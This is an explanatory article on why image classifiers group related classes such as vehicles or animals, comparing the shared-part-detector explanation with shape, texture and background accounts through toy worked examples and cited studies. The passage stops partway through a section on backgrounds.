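# Shared part detectors and the clustering of related classes in image classifiers

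## How class clusters appear in an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "golden retriever". In a trained classifier, pictures of related classes, such as buses and trucks, produce similar activity inside the network. When the network misclassifies a bus, it usually labels it as another vehicle and rarely as an animal. This happens even though the usual training procedure gives every class a separate label, and the labels don't indicate that buses have more in common with trucks than with dogs.

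One explanation for class clusters is that classifiers contain detectors for object parts, such as wheels and legs, and that related classes activate the same detectors. There are competing explanations, and the evidence for and against each comes from a few measurements that are easiest to follow on a very small example.

### From pixels to class scores

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and passes it through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the dominant design from 2012 until about 2020, most layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the picture, multiplies the values beneath it at every position and adds up the products to produce a map of where its pattern occurs. The first layer works on pixels and each later layer works on the maps from the layer before,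 so later filters can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. A *unit* is one of these maps, also called a channel, or one neuron in layers without maps. Its *activation* is a number that measures how strongly the pattern it detects is present. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into patches and mix information between them, but they also end in a layer of units.

Near the end, the network condenses the picture into one list of activations, the final activation vector h. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard test subject, h has 2,048 entries. The last step is simple arithmetic. Every class c has its own *readout weights* w_c, one per unit, plus a constant b_c, and its score is

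score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

where the dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

Suppose a classifier has only three units and three classes, with all constants at zero. The numbers below are invented.

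| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation, garbage truck | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average activation, school bus | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average activation, golden retriever | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Readout weights, garbage truck | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Readout weights, school bus | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Readout weights, golden retriever | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A typical garbage truck gives h = (4, 2, 1). The truck score is then 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, the bus score is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 and the retriever score is −4 + 2 + 1 = −1. Softmax converts these into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

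### Similarity, confusion and ablation

A *class mean* is the average activation vector over all images of a class. The top three rows of the table are class means. A common way to compare two class means is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.95 between the truck and the bus, and 0.46 between the retriever and either vehicle. A *similarity matrix* is a table of these values for every pair of classes or every pair of images. A *class cluster* is a set of classes whose means are closer to one another than to the means of other classes, such as the truck and the bus here.

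A *confusion matrix* counts the network's predictions without using its activations, with one row per true class and one column per predicted class. If the network classifies 40 of 50 garbage truck images as "truck", 9 as "bus" and 1 as "retriever", the truck row is 40, 9, 1. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalised form, in which each entry is a fraction of the row's images, so the same row becomes 0.80, 0.18, 0.02. The matrix need not be symmetric, since a network may misclassify trucks as buses more often than buses as trucks.

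*Ablation* means setting a unit's activation to zero, or to another fixed value, to see what changes. With unit 2 at zero, the typical truck scores 3 as a truck and 5 as a bus, so the classifier labels it a bus. With unit 1 at zero, it scores 1 as a truck, −1 as a bus and 3 as a retriever, so the classifier labels it a retriever. Both labels are wrong, but only the second is outside the vehicle cluster.

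### ImageNet and WordNet

Much of the research on class clusters uses ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs in over 20,000 categories. Its best-known subset comes from a 2012 competition and has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The convolutional network AlexNet won that competition by a wide margin, and the subset has been a standard test since.

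The class names are nouns from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. Its "is a kind of" links form the *WordNet hierarchy*, with very general concepts at the top and the ImageNet classes at the bottom. In the examples traced in *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025), the path from golden retriever to "entity" has 18 levels, including retriever, sporting dog, hunting dog, dog, canine and carnivore. The path from garbage truck has only 12, including "motor vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle", and the path from coral reef has 8. The classes are also spread unevenly across categories. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) counts 522 artefacts and 398 animals, 123 of them domestic, but only seven fungi and two plants.

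WordNet also records part relations, such as a car having a wheel, but the class tree does not use them. A match between a network's clusters and the tree therefore does not show whether wheels, or anything else about the pictures, produced the match.

### Two facts under one name

"Clustering" can mean that related classes have similar activations, or that the classifier mistakes related classes for each other. The two often occur together, but the toy classifier shows why they need not. The truck score minus the bus score is 2 × (unit 2 − unit 3). Unit 1 contributes most to the similarity between the two class means, but it cancels out of this difference, so it has no effect on which vehicle scores higher. As long as units 2 and 3 are reliable, the network never confuses the two. Unit 1 does keep the retriever's score low, so if the network misclassifies a truck, it labels it a bus. A unit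 shared by two classes may therefore explain which wrong label the network gives without explaining why it makes errors.

Real networks can also represent related classes similarly without confusing them. Malashin and colleagues trained a large convolutional network, ResNet-152, until it classified nearly all its training images correctly. The class means for those images still grouped by WordNet category up to the last round of training, although the grouping gradually faded. The network classified only 65% of new images correctly, so this result holds only for the training set. The grouping fades towards an arrangement in which every class is equally far from every other. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that very late in training the class means approach this arrangement, with equal lengths when measured from their common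 centre and equal angles between them.

The labels can even pull unrelated classes together. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five odd pairs, such as "airplane & dog", and trained a network on the merged labels. Airplanes and dogs ended up close together in the final layer. Each merged cluster still split into two smaller ones, which Yang and colleagues used to recover the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images. Two classes can evidently be close together on the scale of the whole space and still be easy to tell apart.

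Wrong labels can also make a classifier appear to confuse classes that don't have similar activations. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked ImageNet's validation labels against two independent human relabellings. By the main one, 11.1% of the labels are wrong (15.7% by the other), and a further 30% of the images show several labelled objects. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the images, and 28% of these have a wrong label. The network may have recognised the object in these mislabelled images correctly, but the confusion matrix still records a mistake.

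The ImageNet class list itself has faults. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found pairs in which one class is part of another, such as wing and airplane or monitor and desktop computer, and duplicate pairs, such as "missile" and "projectile, missile". They estimate that faults of this general kind affect about 5% of the classes. Human annotators presumably confuse similar-looking classes too, so some of the error pattern in any ImageNet classifier probably comes from the data.

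Filus and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of clustering overlap in eight networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They linked classes by the similarity of their readout weights, then separately by how often the network confused them, and counted the links that appeared in both sets. The overlap varied between networks and tended to be larger in those whose readout weights linked classes that are closer in WordNet.

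### Blocks in the confusion matrix

Alsallakh and colleagues also produced the best-known result on confusions between classes. They ran publicly available convolutional networks, pretrained on the 1,000 classes, on the validation images and built the confusion matrices. Because the order of classes in a confusion matrix is arbitrary, they rearranged the rows and columns to put similar classes side by side. Two large blocks appeared along the diagonal, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and the other of artefacts such as vehicles and devices. Together they contained more than 98% of all errors. Rearranging the classes within each block revealed smaller blocks that captured most of the remaining confusions. AlexNet, for instance, separated dogs from other classes but often mistook one breed for another.

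Sorting the classes by the WordNet hierarchy produced the same grouping. This surprised Alsallakh and colleagues, because none of the classifiers had used the hierarchy in training.

Chance accounts for some of that 98%. If one splits the class list into two random groups of roughly equal size, about half of all errors will stay inside a group. The rearrangement also followed the networks' own pattern of similarity, which favours a high figure, and the paper gives no breakdown by network. The result is best read as a finding about the convolutional networks of the mid-2010s, and the percentage as a rough figure.

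The results of Malashin and colleagues allow a stricter check, because they fixed three groups in advance from WordNet: 522 artefacts, 398 animals and the 80 remaining classes. Their ResNet-50 predicted the right class for 79% of validation images and a class from the right group for 97.7%. This means that 89% of its errors (18.7 of every 21) stayed inside the right group. The same arithmetic gives 88% or 89% for a smaller ResNet, MobileNet-V3 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Random groups of the same sizes would hold only 41% to 44% of the errors. These figures are not directly comparable with the 98%, because there are three groups instead of two and the third includes classes as different as mountains and people. But they are safer to rely on, and they show that the pattern is not limited to convolutional networks. Malashin and colleagues also note that the errors only partly match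 the WordNet tree.

These networks were trained recently, but their designs date from 2015 to 2020, and evidence on newer models is thinner and less direct. Fröhlich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a more recent vision transformer on small image sets. The classes that the networks confused with each other formed groups, such as animals or trees, while errors between groups declined. Filus and colleagues examined DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, and CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. In both, the classes with the most similar activations shared a WordNet ancestor at an average depth of about 7.5 to 7.9, at least as deep as in most of the ordinary classifiers. Filus and colleagues call this level specific, although for a golden retriever, depth 7 is only "animal".

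There is only weak evidence about models that answer questions about pictures in words. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) tested several of them on multiple-choice questions about bird and plant species. Accuracy rose markedly, to as much as 90% for Qwen2.5-VL, when the wrong options were random instead of similar to the right one. This is consistent with these models still confusing mainly related classes, but it doesn't show which classes they confuse, as a confusion matrix would. No one seems to have recounted the blocks in the confusion matrix for the largest vision models of 2026.

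Related classes cluster in a classifier's activations and errors, even though ordinary training treats every class as equally distinct from every other. Why this happens is an open question. One possible explanation is that related classes activate the same part detectors, which are units that respond reliably to one nameable object part, such as a wheel, and rarely to anything else. Another is that related classes share units, but most of these detect other visual features, such as overall shape, pose, texture or background. A third is that networks learn features for whole categories, such as "vehicle" or "mammal".

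## The case that shared part detectors produce the clusters

Horses and cows both have legs and torsos, while cars and buses both have wheels and windows. A classifier that must recognise all four can use one leg detector for both animals and one wheel detector for both vehicles. Pictures of horses and cows then activate the leg detector and pictures of vehicles do not, which makes the class means of the two animals more similar. On this account, the clusters are a side effect of sharing detectors, which lets the classifier recognise many classes with fewer detectors.

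Psychologists and computer vision researchers worked out parts of this argument before deep networks became common. Their findings partly support it but also complicate it.

### Parts in human categories

Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, studied the attributes people list for categories at three levels: general (furniture), basic (chair) and specific (kitchen chair). People normally name things at the basic level. For objects, parts made up 20% of the attributes at the general level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the specific level. For plants and animals, the figures were 40%, 52% and 38%.

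They also counted how many categories in a set had each attribute. Among ten kinds of bird, such as the owl and the sparrow, the median part belonged to all ten and the median other attribute to only two. Fish gave the same result, and for tables the medians were nine and two, but for trees both were three. The pattern reversed for basic-level categories. Among 20 kinds of animal, including bees and various mammals, the median part belonged to 2.5 kinds and the median other attribute to 4. For 20 kinds of vehicle, the medians were 3 and 6.

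So different birds share their parts, but different basic-level animals tend to differ in theirs. This fits the explanation well for narrow classes, since two breeds of dog have the same parts and AlexNet often confused breeds. It fits less well for basic-level pairs such as horse and cow or car and bus. These pairs don't rule the explanation out, because it only requires horses to share more parts with cows than with cars, and Tversky and Hemenway didn't test this, as they counted only within each general category. But their findings do suggest that shared parts should produce tighter clusters in some categories than in others. People judged a few parts, such as tails and eyes, to be common to animals in general, but agreed on no attributes for furniture.

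These lists also consist of words, but the classifier receives only pictures. Some of the listed parts would be invisible in a photograph, and the count of parts included materials, such as the wood of a guitar.

The psychologist Murphy (1991) suggested that basic-level categories may be special because they are informative and distinct from one another, and that parts merely accompany these properties because real objects in a category happen to share them. In Tversky and Hemenway's own data, the role of parts is hard to separate from that of other attributes. They scored each item by the parts it shared with the rest of its category, then by the other attributes it shared. The two scores predicted ratings of the item's typicality equally well and correlated highly with each other. The same problem arises in classifiers when related classes have both similar parts and similar activations,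 because the classes may share other attributes too.

### Shared features before deep learning

Engineers had a practical reason to share parts. If every class needs its own detectors, the number of detectors grows in proportion to the number of classes. In 2002 Krempp, Geman and Amit built a system that learned mathematical symbols one at a time, reused the parts it already had and added new ones only when necessary. The number of parts grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of symbols. Work on explicit part models continued alongside the early deep networks, for instance in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing* (2013).

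The closest precursor to this explanation is the method in *Sharing Visual Features for Multiclass and Multiview Object Detection*, by Torralba, Murphy (a different Murphy) and Freeman (2007). They trained detectors for 21 kinds of object, including mugs, traffic lights, chairs and pedestrians. Each detector computes a score by adding up the outputs of many simple rules. A rule checks whether a small image fragment matches the picture near an expected position, and outputs one value if the match exceeds a threshold and another if it does not. In each round of training, the algorithm searches for the rule and the set of classes that together reduce the total error most, and all the classes in that set then use the rule.

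The number of features needed for a fixed level of performance grew linearly with the number of classes under separate training, but only roughly logarithmically under joint training. Joint training also needed fewer examples. For 12 different kinds of object, each feature served 5.4 classes on average, and sharing helped about as much as doubling the training set. For 12 views of a car, which resemble one another more, each feature served 7 views, and sharing helped as much as having nearly five times the data. This larger benefit for similar classes is probably the best argument that learning will favour shared detectors for related classes.

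Torralba and colleagues then measured the similarity of two classes by the number of features they shared, adjusted for how many each class used, and arranged the classes in a tree by similarity. They also remarked that a detector is more likely to confuse two objects the more features they share, but they did not measure this. Together these steps contain most of the explanation for the clusters.

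The experiment is weaker support for *parts*, because few of the features would qualify as part detectors. Joint training mostly selected generic arrangements of edges. When Torralba and colleagues trained a detector for a traffic sign alone, it used recognisable pieces of the sign, but when they trained it with 20 other classes, it used edge patterns that were also useful for detecting the other objects. In a separate experiment on faces, the features did not correspond neatly to eyes, noses or mouths.

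Sharing also need not depend on how closely the classes are related. Torralba and colleagues illustrate this with the characters "R", "3" and "b". "R" and "3" share a curve at the top right, "R" and "b" share a vertical stroke, and "b" and "3" share a curve at the bottom right, so no tree can represent all three relations. In their tests on real objects, one feature helped to detect both heads and trash cans. *DeepID-Net* (2014), a neural network for detecting 200 kinds of object, uses one circular pattern for car wheels, the bulbs of traffic lights and the keys of iPods. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) examines a model of neural responses to pictures of bodies. In that model, long structures on ordinary objects appear to activate the same dimensions as arms and shoulders.

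Objects that appear together can also share part detectors. *No Spare Parts* (Mettes, van Gemert and Snoek, 2015) describes a classifier that selects one pool of part detectors for all its categories. Detectors from pictures of cats and dogs helped it recognise sofas, since pets often lie on them, and detectors for parts of people helped it recognise horses. If shared detectors of this kind alone produced the clusters, sofas would be closer to cats.

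Crossovers like these are consistent with the explanation, since clusters only require related classes to share more detectors than unrelated ones do. They may even support it, because Malashin and colleagues found that the errors of ImageNet classifiers only partly match the WordNet tree, as expected if the detector sharing behind those errors doesn't follow a tree structure.

Torralba and colleagues had to build sharing into their algorithm, but a neural network's architecture already provides it. Every unit in the final layer has a readout weight for every class, so a leg detector that develops for horses is immediately available for cows. A separate leg detector for each of ImageNet's 398 animal classes would take up about a fifth of ResNet-50's 2,048 final units.

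### How a shared unit affects distance

The effect of shared detectors on class means follows from the formula for squared distance. For two class means a and b in a layer with n units, it is

d²(a, b) = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²

The squared distance between two classes is a sum of one term per unit. A unit that is equally active in both classes adds zero to it. If the same unit is silent in a third class, it adds the square of its activation to the squared distance between that class and each of the first two. A shared detector therefore moves both classes away from the classes in which it is silent, by the same amount and in the same direction, without bringing the two closer together.

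Suppose a layer has eight units. Four detect parts, and each of the four classes also has its own unit. The class means are as follows.

| | Leg | Torso | Wheel | Window | Horse only | Cow only | Car only | Bus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

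The horse and the cow differ only in their own two units, so the squared distance between them is 2. The horse and the car also differ in the four part detectors, so the squared distance between them is 6. Likewise, the two vehicles are at a squared distance of 2, and every animal is at a squared distance of 6 from every vehicle. Without the part detectors, every pair of classes would be at a squared distance of 2 and there would be no clusters. Class means approach this equidistant arrangement very late in training.

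Strong units have a disproportionate effect on distance. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016) point out in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* that multiplying one dimension by a weight w multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by w². If the leg unit were twice as active in both animals, the squared distance between horse and car would rise from 6 to 9, while the squared distance between horse and cow would stay at 2.

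Cosine similarity, unlike distance, depends on the active units that two classes share. It is the sum of the products of matching activations, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so a shared unit adds directly to the similarity. The horse and the cow have two active units in common and each vector has a length of √3, which gives a cosine of 2/3, or 0.67. The cosine between an animal and a vehicle is 0. Doubling the leg activation raises the cosine between horse and cow to 0.83, and removing the leg unit lowers it to 0.5. Neither change affects the distance between them.

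A unit that is active for every class also affects distance and cosine differently. Suppose a ninth unit has an activation of 1 for all four classes, perhaps because it detects that the photograph contains an object at all. It leaves the distances unchanged but raises the cosine from 0.67 to 0.75 within a pair and from 0 to 0.25 across pairs, so horses and buses now appear somewhat similar. Researchers can remove this effect by subtracting the average over all classes from each class mean before they compute the cosine. Without that step, a high cosine between two classes may come from units that are active for every class.

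### How a shared unit affects errors

Now suppose the readout weights of each class equal its class mean and all constants are zero. A typical horse picture scores 3 as a horse (leg, torso and the horse's own unit), 2 as a cow (leg and torso) and 0 as a car or a bus. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 68% for horse, 25% for cow and 7% for the two vehicles together. The correct class gets the highest probability, and most of the rest goes to the related class, as in real confusion matrices.

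Setting the leg unit to zero lowers the horse score from 3 to 2 and the cow score from 2 to 1, while the vehicle scores stay at 0. The table below compares this with the effect of removing the horse's own unit.

| | Horse | Cow | Car or bus | Odds of horse against cow | Vehicles' share of the probability on wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units working | 68% | 25% | 7% | 2.7 to 1 | 21% |
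| Leg unit at zero | 61% | 22% | 17% | 2.7 to 1 | 42% |
| Horse-only unit at zero | 44% | 44% | 12% | 1 to 1 | 21% |

Setting the leg unit to zero more than doubles the vehicles' probability but does not change the odds of horse against cow. Under softmax, the odds between two classes depend only on the difference between their scores. The leg unit contributes equally to the horse and cow scores, so it cancels out of that difference, as unit 1 did for the truck and the bus.

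By the derivation, removing a detector that horses and cows share should increase confusion between these animals and classes outside their group. It should not make it easier to tell horses from cows, even though shared detectors make the two look alike to the classifier. The probability of "cow" on a horse picture does fall slightly, from 25% to 22%, but that probability moves to the vehicles, and the classifier is no better at distinguishing the two animals. A test that tracked only the probability of "cow" could mistake this drop for an improvement.

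A rise in the vehicles' probability is not a clear sign on its own either, since removing the horse's own unit also raises it, from 7% to 12%. The last two columns of the table separate the cases better. Removing a shared part detector doubles the vehicles' share of the wrong answers without changing the odds within the pair, while removing a class's own unit changes those odds but not the vehicles' share.

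The typical horse is still labeled "horse" in the first two rows, so these probabilities are not error rates. Errors come from untypical pictures, where activations are weaker or other objects intrude. If a picture's horse score has fallen closer to the vehicle scores, a smaller disturbance is enough to get it labeled "car". Hiding part of the horse can have the same effect as an ablation. If tall grass covers its legs and nothing else in the picture changes the activations, the scores are again 2, 1, 0 and 0.

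### Where the assumptions can fail

The example assumes that both animals activate the leg unit equally. This is plausible for horses and cows. *Joint Object and Part Segmentation using Deep Learned Potentials* (2015), which describes a system for labelling objects and their parts in pictures, gives horse legs and cow legs as an example of parts with very similar shapes and appearances. The system uses one label for such parts, but its designers chose the groups by hand, so the example reflects their judgement rather than something a network learned. The assumption is doubtful for more distantly related animals. Murphy notes that two parts with the same name may not be the same part, and asks the reader to picture a bird with a cat's legs.

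If cows activate the leg unit only half as strongly as horses do, and their readout weight is also half as large, the squared distance between horse and cow rises to 2.25 and the unit begins to separate them. Removing the unit now lowers the odds of horse over cow on a horse picture from 4.5:1 to 2.7:1, but raises the odds of cow over horse on a cow picture from 2.1:1 to 2.7:1. An average over both classes could hide most of these opposite changes, so a test should report horses mistaken for cows separately from cows mistaken for horses.

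Unequal readout weights have a similar effect. Suppose both animals activate the leg unit fully, but its weight is 1.5 for "horse" and 0.5 for "cow". The unit then adds one more point to "horse" than to "cow" for every picture with legs, including pictures of cows, and a typical cow scores 2.5 for both labels. Removing the unit would help cows and hurt horses. Training is unlikely to produce such weights if the activations are equal, because a constant in the score formula could have the same effect. But in real networks the activations vary from picture to picture, and the weights for two related classes probably never match exactly.

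A third assumption is that no later layer compensates for the loss. The example removes a unit in the final layer, but a network may detect parts several layers earlier. A later unit might respond to a signal from either the leg or the torso detector. Removing the leg detector would then change nothing as long as the torso was visible, even though the network does use legs. Removing a shared part can also increase confusion inside the group. If the horse's own unit takes part of its input from the leg detector and loses half its activation along with it, a horse picture scores 1.5 as a horse and 1 as a cow, and the odds of horse over cow drop from 2.7 to 1.6. The prediction is therefore most reliable for units in the last layer and less reliable the earlier the unit is.

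The example also gives each part a single unit. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied a convolutional network and six kinds of vehicle, and argued that groups of units represent parts better than single filters do. Some of the activity patterns they found matched several parts that look alike, such as the centre of a bicycle wheel and the chain ring.

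Spreading a part across several units leaves similarity largely unchanged. If a leg activates four units at 0.5 each instead of one unit at 1, and no other part uses those four, all the distances and cosines in the example stay the same. Ablation results change much more, because setting one of the four units to zero removes only a quarter of the leg's contribution. The vehicles' probability on a horse picture then rises from 7% to about 9% instead of 17%. A weak effect from removing single units could therefore mean either that parts do not matter or that the network spreads each part across several units. Researchers would have to remove the whole group to find out.

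### What the explanation predicts

The explanation makes four predictions that researchers can check in a trained network.

1. **Part detectors exist.** They may be single units or small groups of units. A unit that responds to wheels, clock faces and plates does not count: it is a circle detector, and clusters built on such units would favour the view that the shared features are mostly not parts.

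2. **Related classes share these detectors most.** A leg unit should be active for many animals and few vehicles. Overlap alone is not enough. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, trace the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise a class, and these connections overlap more for related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, than for unrelated ones. Their method compares each picture with a copy in which the whole object has been painted over, so the common connections could carry parts, overall shape, fur or the category "dog".

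3. **Part overlap predicts similarity beyond category.** Among pairs of classes that are equally close in the WordNet hierarchy, those with more visible parts in common should have more similar class means. Classes whose parts and category disagree are especially useful. A dolphin is a mammal with fins, and if parts produce the clusters, its class mean should lie nearer to those of fish than its place in WordNet suggests. Its outline is also fish-like, however, so a good test has to control for shape as well.

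4. **Ablation moves errors out of the group.** Removing a part detector that related classes share should send more of their misclassified pictures to unrelated classes, while the odds between the related classes stay roughly the same. Pictures of classes without the part should be almost unaffected: in the example, the scores of a car picture do not change at all when the leg unit is at zero. The comparison should be with units that are equally active but belong to one class, because removing any useful unit makes a classifier less certain.

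## The case for shared shape, pose, texture and background

The derivation of clusters from shared detectors does not depend on the detectors responding to parts. If the leg unit in the horse and cow example responded to brown fur instead, with the same activations, every distance, cosine and probability would stay the same. Horses and cows have similar fur and similar outlines, and photos often show them from the side in a field. A detector for any of these features would separate both animals from cars and buses, so the clusters alone cannot show that parts are responsible.

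The rival explanation is that most shared units detect shape, pose, texture or background. The evidence for it comes from inspecting units that respond to whole groups of classes, and from experiments that change one aspect of a picture at a time.

### Units that respond to a whole group

Alsallakh and colleagues looked for shared features inside GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from the mid-2010s. They ran ImageNet pictures through it and averaged each unit's response over all pictures of each class. The resulting table, which they call a response map, has one row per class, in WordNet order, and one column per unit, so a unit that responds to a group of related classes has a bright block in its column.

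To find such units, they computed a relevance score for each unit N and group G:

R_G(N) = (lower quartile of N's responses to pictures in G) / (upper quartile of N's responses to all other pictures)

A unit's response to a picture is the sum of its activations over all positions. Three quarters of the group's pictures produce responses above the group's lower quartile, while only a quarter of the other pictures produce responses above the upper quartile for those pictures. The score is high if the unit responds to most pictures in the group and to few outside it.

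Suppose a unit's responses to five pictures of wheeled vehicles are 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and its responses to five other pictures are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 8. The lower quartile inside the group is 6 and the upper quartile outside it is 2, so the score is 6/2 = 3. A unit that responded to both sets in the same way would score at most 1.

If the outside picture with a response of 8 had a response of 800 instead, the score would still be 3. A unit can therefore rank high for wheeled vehicles and also respond strongly to a second group, as long as that group makes up less than a quarter of the other pictures.

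Alsallakh and colleagues found units of this kind. No unit in an early layer was specific to wheeled vehicles. In a later layer, the highest-scoring units separated wheeled vehicles from other classes, but some units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute this to pose features that the two groups share. They don't describe the pose, but it could plausibly be a long body seen from the side. These units probably don't detect wheels. They also can't be the reason vehicles and mammals form separate clusters, because a unit that is equally active for both adds nothing to the distance between them.

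Combinations of shape and pose features distinguished birds, mammals and insects, and background features helped distinguish fishes and geological formations. Colour features and some texture features were often active for classes from several groups. No unit responded much more strongly to "devices" than to other classes. Alsallakh and colleagues infer that devices vary so much that the network learns separate features for each class. If they are right, and if shared units explain why related classes cluster, devices should form a looser cluster than birds.

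Two further results favour features other than parts. Linear classifiers trained on the early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the network's output did. Early layers detect fairly simple patterns, so the split between natural objects and artefacts may not need detectors for legs or wheels. Alsallakh and colleagues also converted the validation pictures to greyscale. Group-level precision, the fraction of pictures labelled as members of a group that belong to it, fell by 60% for fruits, 43% for vegetables and 67% for dishes. The network now mistook food mainly for members of other groups, such as cookware, fungi and fishes. The derivation predicts that errors move outside the group when a classifier loses a shared feature, which here was colour.

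The evidence from the response map is mostly visual, however. Alsallakh and colleagues judged what a unit detects from the pictures that activate it most, and they don't report how many group-level units detect shape, pose, background or parts. Their findings show that GoogLeNet has shared features other than part detectors, but not that these outnumber the part detectors.

### Texture and small patches

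Fur, feathers and scales are obvious candidates for features that related animals share. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how much convolutional networks (CNNs) depend on texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these hybrids from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle.

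People and networks then classified the hybrids. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another convolutional network. The networks' preference depended on the training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures.

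Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use overall shape. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its filters reduced to a single position, so each final activation depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches lie, so five loose wheels would count as more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

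BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures when it used 33-pixel patches. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, which matches AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. Ordinary networks also behave somewhat like BagNets. VGG-16's class scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures that kept local detail but destroyed the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks depended more on relations between distant regions.

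These experiments make it less likely that the networks of the 2010s recognised objects by assembling parts into a whole. They are weaker evidence about clusters, because they measure what a network needs to classify an object, and a texture can be useful for that without being common to related classes. One example from Geirhos and colleagues even suggests that similar texture does not group related classes. For a patch of elephant skin, ResNet-50's top predictions after "Indian elephant" were the indri, a kind of lemur, and the black swan. For an ordinary photograph of a tabby cat, the next predictions were the grey fox and the Siamese cat. A single example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the observation that some texture units in GoogLeNet contribute to unrelated classes.

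Two findings behind the rival explanation also seem to conflict. Alsallakh and colleagues found that shape and pose distinguish groups of classes, while Geirhos and colleagues found that networks usually rely more on texture than on shape. Both could be true if networks used shape to find the group and texture to pick the class within it, but the texture result is now in doubt.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the hybrids favour texture over shape by spreading it across the whole picture, including the background. The texture also carries colours and pieces of outline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which category a texture came from. Their test shows shape and texture in separate, cleaner pictures. ResNet-50's texture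 bias was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the hybrids, where 0.5 means no bias. Kim and colleagues chose categories that people recognise easily by shape, such as clocks, or by texture, such as strawberries, so the result may not hold for typical classes.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed surfaces to weaken texture, and removed colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

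| | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | Vision transformer (ViT) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape disrupted | 97% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Local shape disrupted | 76% | 28% | 62% | 64% | 76% |
| Texture weakened | 98% | 80% | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues define local shape as shape at the level of parts, so this result supports the parts explanation. It also limits what BagNets can show about ordinary networks. The squares in the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than BagNet's largest patches, yet shuffling them removed most of ResNet-50's accuracy. But shuffling also creates false edges and cuts through features, so part of the loss may be an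 artefact.

### Backgrounds

Backgrounds provide a cleaner test than texture because a background can't be part of the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet classes into nine groups by their WordNet ancestors, including dogs, birds, vehicles, insects and fish. They trained networks on pictures with the object covered, for instance by copies of the surrounding background. These networks classified about 40% to 50% of pictures into the correct group, compared with 11% by chance. The size of the covered area revealed some of the answer, since a network trained only on objects against black still reached about 23% accuracy on background-only pictures.

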